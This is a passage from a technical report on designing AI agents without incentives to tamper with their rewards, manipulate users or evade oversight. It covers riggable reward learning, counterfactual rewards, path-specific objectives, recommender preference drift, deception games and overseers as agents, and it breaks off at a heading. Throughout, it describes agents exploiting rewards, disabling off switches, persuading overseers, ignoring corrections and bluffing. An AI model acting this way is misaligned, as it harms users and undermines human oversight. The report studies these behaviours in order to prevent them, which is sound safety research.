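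The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of the low hidden scores may reflect confusion. In a different task, telling the Qwen model its goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that a reasoning version of the model reached without being told. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward, and the gap between the observed and hidden scores widened. They attribute this to models settling on a locally rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one. A model can therefore exploit its reward without planning to, and a fix that changes how the agent plans may not prevent that.

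Good behaviour can also be accidental. In a task that tests whether agents resist interruption, the reasoning model scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked onto it.

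## Learning a reward function the agent cannot influence

Designers who can't write a suitable reward function can have the agent learn one from people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that act on what they have learned so far while they are still learning. Such an agent can optimise the feedback people give it. If one possible goal would earn it more reward than another, the agent gains by steering its learning towards that goal.

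### Asking a parent

In the running example, a child chooses one parent to ask which career to aim for, and that parent's answer determines the child's goal. The banker reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function R_D gives 1, because banking is the easier goal.

An environment μ fully specifies how the world responds to actions, which here means what each parent would answer. The agent has a prior ξ over environments and follows a policy π, which produces a history h of actions and observations. Given a complete history, a learning process ρ assigns probabilities P(R | h, ρ) to the possible reward functions.

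The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, so that for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent's actions can then affect how much it finds out about the reward function, but not what there is to find out.

*Unriggable* is a condition on averages. Write e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R for the average of the reward functions that remain possible after h. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m,

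Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent can't expect to push its learning in a chosen direction.

Whether the child's learning process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| Child's belief | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
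| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever the agent does, its future beliefs about the environment will on average equal its present beliefs, so its actions can't change the average reward function derived from them.

The second row shows that the converse fails. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who hears the mother's answer becomes certain of R_B without knowing what the father would say, so η would have to assign R_B to this environment. A child who hears the father's answer becomes certain of R_D, so η would also have to assign R_D to the same environment, and no rule can do both.

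In a causal diagram of an uninfluenceable process, no path leads from the policy to the reward function, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. An unriggable process may have such a path, as long as its effects cancel out on average.

Even with that cancellation, serious manipulation is possible. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns 1 if its opponent wins, so it has an incentive to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

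Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions. The counterpart can require strange goals, such as a reward function of 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D for the child when both parents say banker in the coin-flip version of the parent example. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so even the chess agent's swap is optimal under some uninfluenceable process. Uninfluenceability therefore ensures that the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, but designers still have to choose the right facts.

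### Accepting a loss to get an easier goal

The agent judges a policy by the reward function it will end up with:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

If the learning process is riggable, this can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right.

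| | Judged by R_B | Judged by R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both standards. But asking him gives the child R_D and a reward of 1, while asking the mother gives the child R_B and a reward of 9. The optimal child therefore asks the mother, and gives up 1 unit of reward for a goal that is easier to satisfy.

An agent that optimises an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, there are other candidate reward functions that would make the optimal agent accept such a loss, even if the structure of the learning process stays the same. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with the present candidates but lead the agent to accept a certain loss when designers change them.

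### The parent example as an experiment

Armstrong and colleagues also built the example as a small gridworld. Money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and every step, including the last, subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent continues to assign equal probability to the two reward functions.

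The experiment compares two agents trained with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, with 1,000 runs of each setup. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent adopts the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother, whose answer counts as correct in the experiment.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
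|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

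In the second row, the standard agent avoids both parents. If it asked either one, it would have to pursue the stethoscope for a reward of at most 1, so it stays undecided and takes the money, which it values at half of 10. Under the correct reward function, taking the money earns nothing and uses up a step.

In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, it earns 9.7 or 0.7, and when they disagree it pursues the wrong goal and earns −0.3. The average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45.

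That figure depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father were the authority, the same behaviour would earn 5.2. The refusal to ask is stronger evidence of a fault in the learning process, since both parents would have given the same answer.

### Learning the intended reward directly

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the reward function the user actually intends, Θ_*, and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way. The agent starts with a prior over Θ_* and updates it by Bayes' rule:

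P(Θ_* | data, states, actions) ∝ P(Θ_*) × P(data, states | Θ_*, actions)

In the diagram, Θ_* has arrows to the rewards and to the user's data, and no action has a path to Θ_*. The agent can influence the data, but every path from the data to a reward runs through the agent's later actions. The agent can therefore benefit from changing the data only if the change helps it choose better actions.

Claim 4 in the reward-tampering paper is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. The claim assumes that the data affects the world only through the agent, that the intended reward function doesn't help predict how the world will change, and that rewards don't depend directly on the data.

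In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible, whereas the TI-ignoring agent met the user only because the user was on its shortest route. For the direct learner to seek out the user, the programmer must have it judge each possible future by what it would have learned in that future. An agent that instead plans with its current best guess about Θ_* is TI-ignoring and has no incentive to ask.

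### Learning what the user would have said

The second construction uses a *counterfactual reward function*. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of a reward written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write there in an hour's time, it can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing the message, because its own message isn't evidence of what that person would have written.

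Designers can apply this to any learning process ρ by choosing a fixed policy π_safe and defining

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_safe, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

This is the distribution over reward functions that ρ would have produced in environment μ if the agent had followed π_safe. It depends only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

Everitt and colleagues draw it as a *twin network*, a diagram with two copies of most of the world. In one copy, the agent's chosen actions produce the actual states and the actual updates to its reward function. In the other, π_safe chooses the actions, which produce counterfactual states and updates. The copies share a starting state and a user with the same intentions. Each reward node takes its state from the actual copy and its reward function from the counterfactual one, so the agent is rewarded for what actually happens, according to the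 reward function it would have been given if π_safe had chosen the actions.

No path leads from the agent's actual actions to the counterfactual reward function. The actual reward function can still be evidence about the counterfactual one, so under the three assumptions of the previous section (private, uninformative and state-based reward functions), the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one (Claim 5). For example, suppose π_safe goes to the user and stays there. An agent that knows how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects them.

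### Interrogation and ignored corrections

Under both claims, the agent still has an incentive to gain information. Designers often want this, but it could also lead an agent to interrogate the user forcefully about their preferences. Uninfluenceability doesn't prevent such interrogation, because it changes how fast the agent learns without changing what the agent is learning about.

Both designs can also lead the agent to disregard a correction. A direct learner relies on a model of how the user's words relate to what they want, and the designers have to supply that model. The agent can't learn this model from experience because it never observes the intended reward.

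Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user wants rocks, and the user says "diamonds". If the designers told it that users misspeak 5% of the time, the probability that the user wants diamonds rises to 0.83 and the agent switches to collecting diamonds. If they told it 30%, the probability rises only to 0.37 and the agent keeps collecting rocks. A second correction would then raise it to 0.58 if the agent treated the user's mistakes as independent. If the agent assumed that a confused user stays confused, the probability would remain at 0.37.

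The designers don't need to specify this model, because a counterfactual agent can learn from experience how the user makes corrections, provided the user would make them in the same way under π_safe. But the agent may ignore any correction that the user would not have made under π_safe. Suppose the real agent scratches the floor while pushing rocks, and the user adds a penalty for scratches. An agent that had gone to the user and stayed there would have scratched nothing, so the user would have had no reason to add the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues value human feedback during learning partly because it lets people correct a reward function when the agent finds an unintended way to exploit it, but a counterfactual agent could disregard those corrections.

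### Changing the learning process while it runs

If the learning process is wrong, people will want to change it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". The agent's behaviour affects whether and how people change the process, so the agent can influence the goal it ends up with.

Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore specify much of it in advance. Even "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can't satisfy in unintended ways. If a definition is wrong, the property that stops the agent from steering its learning also stops people from correcting the definition during use. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

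Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring design. The agent plans as if its current learning process will not change, so it has no incentive to prevent or encourage changes to that process. If the learning starts to cause problems, the user can therefore replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent can still prepare for what it may learn about its goal.

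This only partly answers the warning. The agent's actions can still affect how people modify the process, and the safeguard is that the agent ignores this effect when it plans. Like the TI-ignoring agent in the gridworld, it may also accidentally damage the means people use to correct it.

### When there is no single preference to learn

Direct learning assumes that the user has one intended reward function for the agent to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, because people's preferences change and AI systems can change them. The paper adds a variable θ to the Markov decision process for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates an action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ.

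They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every R_θ that the person could come to hold. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially doesn't want it to, even if his future self would believe them. If he came to believe them, he would want the system to keep showing them, even to a future self who had stopped believing.

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment loses 100 the first time it shows him a theory and gains 100 each time after that. Over any horizon longer than two steps, it does best by converting him. A system that always uses his initial preferences does not try to convert him, but if he was already a believer when it learned those preferences, it will try to keep him a believer.

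Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious flaw:

| How the objective judges the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| By their final preferences | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| By their initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
| By the preferences they would have had without the system | Can't count improvements the system helps them make |
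| By their preferences at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | May permit little beyond inaction |
| By their preferences at each moment, looking one step ahead | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| By whether any reachable preferences rate it worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

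The fourth objective closely resembles a counterfactual reward function with inaction as the safe policy, and it doesn't stop a system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants to be a poet but won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Left alone, he would keep his ambition, so the objective still scores his life by it. The assistant therefore scores highest by making him a poet and keeping him one, although he would then rate each step at −10. The assistant gains nothing by changing the preferences used to score it, but in satisfying those preferences it changes Derek's actual ones.

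Their argument against a single right target also rests on a limit of the formal model. The same states, actions and numbers as in Bob's case can describe influence that seems desirable if the story behind them is different. If so, a designer cannot determine from the model alone which preferences should count, and has to decide on other grounds.

These examples show that an agent that cannot influence the reward function it learns may still be able to influence the person it learned from. They don't prove that no acceptable objective exists, because they are small and the conflict in Bob's case depends on the numbers chosen. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

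### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another approach is to build a system that has no goals about the world, and so none to learn. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from a fixed dataset that records most sources as claims somebody made rather than as facts. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and that dataset.

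They require a training process that does not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of deploying its answers. For instance, developers couldn't choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after release. Developers may add data on what happens after release to a larger dataset for a later training run, but the current run doesn't use it.

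In a causal influence diagram of one training run, the answers are the decision and the training score is the utility. The consequences of releasing the answers have no path to the score, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on any of them. The requirement also rules out some systems that lack this incentive. The recommender that earned predicted clicks had no control incentive on users' later opinions, but the requirement forbids it because its reward came from a forecast of how users would respond.

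The formal version, *consequence-invariance*, is a symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a future fair coin. An invariant predictor satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every question about y given x that it can also answer in rearranged form. The training objective and the training process must have the same symmetry. A predictor that shaded its answers to bring about heads would break it. But the test applies only to futures that the prior treats alike, so it can't detect every preference between a likely future and an unlikely one.

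A trained predictor may also fall short of the posterior and, by accident, contain a goal of its own. The absence of an incentive in the training objective doesn't exclude this, so Bengio and colleagues add a probabilistic bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Before training begins, some share of the predictors at each level of training loss is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C limits how much training can increase it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training has no signal that favours them. They have not measured either quantity in a working system.

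Some predictions also make themselves true, like the bankruptcy forecast in the counterfactual oracle example. If a forecast of survival would save the company, either forecast would be accurate once released, and choosing between them would determine whether the company survives. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit. The same code could use the predictor to plan and act, which would make the whole system an agent. Their guarantee doesn't cover such an agent, so an analyst would need to draw a separate diagram for it, with the agent's objective as the utility.

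## Removing the incentive to manipulate people with path-specific objectives

A recommender has to affect people to be useful, so its designers can't remove every causal path from its actions to what people think and want. But they can stop rewarding it for effects that travel along some of those paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method.

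Path-specific objectives are designed for *delicate state*, a part of the world that is both subtle, meaning designers would struggle to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are a likely example.

A variable can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no defensible ranking, as with political views, or they may have one that nobody trusts the designers to specify. A reward for it may be unenforceable, since a reward function that penalises tampering with itself may stop doing so once the agent has changed it. The law may forbid the reward, as when it would reward a trading program for moving a market price. Or the designers may want the agent to leave the matter to others, as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

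A recommender rewarded only for clicks still gains by changing users' opinions, even though those opinions aren't part of its reward. Penalising every change in opinion would give the agent a reason to stop users from changing their own minds. Farquhar and colleagues want an agent that gains nothing by steering opinions or by preserving them.

Such an agent is safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The method therefore suits variables that are vulnerable to deliberate attacks but resist accidents. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes users type a confirmation before deleting their files protects the files from accidents but not from an attacker.

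### Counting only some effects

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a site that suggests five posts in turn. A user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Users click on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks on one panda post becomes so keen on pandas that they click on every later panda post.

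| Five posts about | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An agent that maximises clicks shows pandas. An agent that maximises the last column shows cats.

The last column uses *path-specific effects*, which Pearl defined in 2001. The analyst chooses a default action ā and which arrows in the diagram to cut. To find the effect of another action a, the analyst recomputes every downstream variable, using inputs as they would have been under ā along the cut arrows and as they are under a along the rest. With cats as the default, the total effect of showing pandas is 2.00 − 0.97 = 1.03 clicks. The effect along paths that avoid the user's opinion is 0.66 − 0.97 = −0.31.

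An agent with a *path-specific objective* chooses the action with the highest path-specific effect on utility. Farquhar and colleagues divide the state at each time step into a delicate part Z and a robust part S, which the agent may influence freely. From the present step onwards, they cut the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from S. The agent then maximises the expected value of

U_{π, a, Z_ā}

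where π is the policy that the agent expects to follow at later steps and Z_ā is the course that the delicate variables would have taken under the default action. This differs from the path-specific effect only by a constant, the expected utility of the default action, so it ranks actions in the same way.

In the cut diagram, no directed path leads from the action to any delicate variable. The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on these variables, so an agent that is optimal for this objective has none. The removed paths still exist in the real world, so the agent's actions may change the delicate variables.

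The formula uses the same nested counterfactual that revealed the agent's incentive in the off-switch example. If the designers treat the switch as delicate, with leaving it alone as the default, disabling it is worth only 0.6 to the agent instead of 0.9, so the agent leaves it alone, which is still worth 0.7.

But if the agent can also persuade the overseer not to make stop requests, with a utility penalty of 0.05, doing so still gives a utility of 0.95. The designers have to treat the request as delicate too, which reduces the value of persuasion to 0.65. An agent with such an objective will still exploit any way of influencing the overseer that its designers forgot to include.

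### What the designers have to choose

The method has four steps:

1. Draw the diagram and name the delicate variables.
2. Choose a default action, and a policy to assume for the agent's later actions.
3. Estimate the *natural course* of the delicate variables, which is what would happen to them under the default.
4. Train the agent on the reward it would get if the delicate variables followed that course.

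The first step is partly an ethical decision. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty to the platform as robust, because they assume that a recommender shouldn't try to shape tastes but may win loyalty with good service.

They suggest three ways to carry out the third step:

| Method | Assumed course of the delicate variables | When it is suitable |
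|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a trusted policy | The designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a chosen rule predicts from the current state | The designers know how the variables usually change |
| Fixed state | No change from the present | The designers can record the present values and expect little change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled because it is based on what a specific alternative policy would have led to. The state baseline does not require simulating another policy, but it is only as good as the designers' knowledge of how things such as people's opinions tend to develop. The fixed state is the simplest baseline, but over a long period it has the same weakness as judging a system by a person's initial preferences, which can lock those preferences in.

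The estimate must not depend on the agent's present action, even indirectly, because that would restore the path the designers cut. The intervention also should not depend on the policy being trained, because then the standard proofs that training converges would no longer apply. If the designers used the actual effects of the agent's actions as the estimate, they would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

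### Why experiments are not enough

If the agent acts only once, designers can in principle estimate the objective by experiment. They can take the default action many times and record the resulting opinions, then measure how often users with each opinion click on each post. Combining the two gives the expected clicks for any post if opinions had developed as they do under the default action.

This doesn't work over several steps. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user more loyal. The designers keep the path from loyalty to more visits and therefore more clicks. But more visits also expose the user to more posts, which change their opinions and their later clicks, and the designers cut this path. To compute the objective, they need to know how loyal the same user would be after the actual recommendation and after the default one, but no experiment can show both.

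Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that this is the general obstacle. Experiments can't identify a path-specific effect if the action influences some variable from which both a kept path and a cut path lead to the outcome. (Farquhar and colleagues' printed version of the condition contains an extra "no", which reverses it.)

Designers therefore need further assumptions about how the actual and default courses of events are related, such as that some of their chance elements are independent. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers can make such assumptions in a simulator, and that weaker assumptions sometimes give bounds on the effect. A poor estimate that is independent of the agent's action doesn't restore the instrumental control incentive, but it can lead the agent to choose badly.

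### An ice cream across the river

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can clear it by barging the person into a river, which earns no reward itself. A corrected return subtracts 11 for barging. It represents what the designers care about but are assumed to be unable to write into the reward.

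| Agent | Ordinary return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The person's position is the delicate variable, and the agent uses the fixed-state method. While the person is on the path, the agent calculates as if they will stay there whatever it does. It therefore gains nothing by barging and takes the long path.

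The agent with random actions sometimes barges by accident. Its calculation then starts with the person already in the river, so it takes the short path for a reward of 10. This raises its ordinary return above 1. The difference between its ordinary return of 1.43 and its corrected return of 0.9 corresponds to about one barge in every 20 runs, at a penalty of 11 each. An agent that still took the long path after an accident would have a lower corrected return, because it would incur the same penalty and then earn 1 instead of 10.

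The agent can therefore adapt to a change in the delicate variable without having a reason to cause it. But it also has no reason to help. If it could pull the person out of the river, doing so would not count toward its objective.

### A recommender that still changes tastes

The second experiment used a simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of small neural networks predicted which articles users would click on. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and each type of user became slightly more interested in the topics the system showed them.

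The networks learned from clicks by gradient descent over 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, a second process, population-based training, replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This favoured networks that had attracted predictable users and made those users' tastes even more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used to select networks for copying. They computed it as if users' preferences had followed their natural course, which they estimated in three ways. The policy baseline simulated the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The state baseline assumed that each user liked their favourite topic slightly more at every step. The fixed-state version used users' initial preferences.

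Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, which Farquhar and colleagues measured as the cosine distance between initial and current preferences. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training time increased by less than 15%.

The path-specific objective removed the reward for changing users' preferences, but preferences still drifted because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate system keeps showing each user the same topics.

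Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, *context swapping*, had a similar problem. It moves each network to a different group of users at every step, so that the network doesn't benefit from changing the tastes of the group it just served. At first this slowed learning, which also slowed the drift. But it later made the networks more accurate, which led to more drift.

The simulation's rules guaranteed some drift, so these results show what can happen when a delicate variable is unstable, but not how unstable real preferences are. Farquhar and colleagues gave no corrected return for this experiment because they didn't know which changes in people's preferences would be desirable.

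### Harm without an incentive

Stability is therefore the method's most demanding assumption. Designers can show that a variable is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that harms it. Showing stability is harder, because a manipulable variable can't withstand every possible behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as a matter of degree that has to be settled empirically. They think it may be reasonable to assume for a reward function that engineers can isolate, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also describe a case where the content that best fits a user's present views happens to radicalise the user. A recommender would show that content even if it had no incentive to change the user's views.

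An off switch can also be unstable. Treating the switch as delicate would not stop the agent whose fastest method drained the switch's power supply, because the path from its choice of method to its speed bonus didn't pass through the switch.

Carroll and colleagues consider this gap serious enough to use a broader definition. By this definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. This includes side effects, so a path-specific objective can create such an incentive even when its diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on preferences.

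They also give an example in which ignoring effects on people makes an agent behave worse. Clickbait gets a good response at first but disillusions users, who then respond less well to everything. An ordinary agent that plans far enough ahead avoids clickbait until the last step, because disillusioned users would reduce its later reward. If the agent instead judges its posts by the preferences users would have had if it had shown them ordinary news, it shows clickbait at every step, because those imagined users never become disillusioned. The ordinary agent's reward depends on its users' state of mind, which gives it a reason to protect them as well as to manipulate them.

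### When two variables change together

In their post, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raise a different objection, about how an agent learns to compute such an objective. In their example, a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys a weapon. Losing to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon makes players overrate it. To stop the game from exploiting this, the designers treat a player's ranking of the weapons as delicate. The game is supposed to choose opponents according to what players would buy if their rankings hadn't changed.

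Suppose the opponent can have either a longsword or an expensive mace that is equally good. Watching an opponent also teaches players how to use that opponent's weapon. The game's records then contain only two kinds of case:

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace |

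To compute its objective, the game must predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but keeping the original ranking. The records contain no such player. A model in which purchases depend on rankings predicts that this player would buy the longsword, while a model in which they depend on skills predicts the mace. Both models fit the records perfectly, but with the skill-based model the game will keep choosing opponents with maces, as it did before the redesign.

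Even if a few players do keep their original ranking, they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The game might then base its treatment of all players on the artist's behaviour.

In the comments, Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent may influence a variable without having a control incentive on it, especially when the variable and utility are statistically dependent. Farquhar and colleagues similarly relate the objection to stability. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

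Armstrong's reply seems right for agents that learn from records of ordinary behaviour. In the recommender simulation, preferences drifted even though the programmers could set them directly and compute the intended score. In the game, the score itself may be wrong, because the effect of rankings can't be separated from the effect of skills in the data. The predicted-clicks redesign had the same weakness when its click model learned from ordinary records.

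One commenter suggested treating skills as delicate too, so that the agent would get no credit for sales that result from teaching players to use the mace. The commenter added that doing this for more and more variables would leave the agent less and less able to pursue sales, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to achieve the same thing. Armstrong and Gorman point to another option, building the counterfactual around a random future event that is independent of everything the agent does now. This works when the designers want the agent to be indifferent to such an event, but a player's ranking of weapons is not an event of that kind.

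### Earlier designs as special cases

Several designs described earlier in this report are path-specific objectives with particular choices of delicate variable and natural course. Farquhar and colleagues also count among them context swapping and *decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but receives feedback on another, drawn separately from the same policy. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore doesn't earn approval for itself.

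| Design | Delicate variable | Assumed natural course |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | Fixed at its present value |
| Rewarding predicted clicks | The user's opinions | Fixed at the original opinions |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | What would happen under a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the reward | A separate sample from the agent's own policy |
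| Context swapping | Not separated from the rest of the state | Conditions in another copy of the environment |
| Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal to ignore effects through one channel, as in causal indifference | The chosen channel | What would follow from a natural decision |

Context swapping is only an approximate match because it reuses the same environments after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it. Taylor's proposal mostly concerned single decisions. The work on reward tampering assumed a private reward function, whereas the general method also allows delicate variables to affect the world directly.

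*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a *policy counterfactual*, which makes the agent's reward function depend on whether some event would have occurred if the agent had always followed a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues don't list the policy counterfactual, but it closely resembles a counterfactual reward function.

Seeing these designs as one family shows that they all depend on stability. Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work hadn't acknowledged this dependence. For example, the TI-ignoring agent may still step on a parameter tile that lies on its shortest route.

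### Deception games and language models

Direct applications of the method seem to be few and small. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) used it to train honest agents in two simple games. In the first, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak defender but can't see which type it faces. The defender earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

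If the opponent attacks only defenders who retreat, a weak defender does best by pretending to be strong. Always defending earns 2.9 on average, while honest behaviour earns 2.8. Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the defender's action to the opponent's decision during training. The defender then gained nothing by bluffing and learned to retreat when weak.

In the second game, one agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports it to another, who bets on what it is. The reporting agent usually profits from a correct bet, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the other agent. It can earn something only by influencing the bet, so removing that path from its objective left it with nothing to learn and eliminated honest communication along with deception.

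Sahbane and colleagues had more success with *shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception and accepts it only if it passes. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and their version checks every possible situation, which would be impractical in large environments.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related design on language models. They used myopic training to remove the agent's incentive to control any state after the next one, so designers don't have to decide which future states are delicate. But an overseer has to judge in advance whether each action will be useful later, and the agent still has an incentive to manipulate that judgement.

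## Modelling the overseer as a second agent

Most of the diagrams so far treat the overseer as a chance node, whose responses follow fixed probabilities whatever policy the agent adopts. Real overseers often adapt. For example, a manager will check an agent's work more often after finding that it cuts corners, and less often after months of good work. An analyst should draw a human or an automated monitor as a decision-maker if they would change their behaviour in response to the agent's policy. Sahbane and colleagues use a similar criterion from Kenton and colleagues, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A filter that blocks a fixed list of commands would not adapt, so it can remain a chance node.

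Drawing the overseer as an agent also brings in the overseer's incentives. Vigilance, for example, requires a human to ask for shutdown whenever it is needed, but the human may not check whether it is needed if checking takes too much effort. The off-switch game between a human and a CIRL agent is already a two-player problem of this kind.

The standard tool is the *multi-agent influence diagram*, which Koller and Milch set out in 2003 as a compact way to represent and solve games. Each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent, and each agent chooses a policy to maximise the expected sum of its own utilities. A set of policies, one for each agent, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Writing π^i for agent i's policy and π^−i for everyone else's, this means that for every agent i and every alternative policy π̂^i,

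E[U^i | π^i, π^−i] ≥ E[U^i | π̂^i, π^−i]

The arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams don't have to represent causes. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) require the arrows to be causal, and add exogenous variables and functions. The resulting model, a *structural causal game*, extends the SCIM to several agents.

### An inspection game

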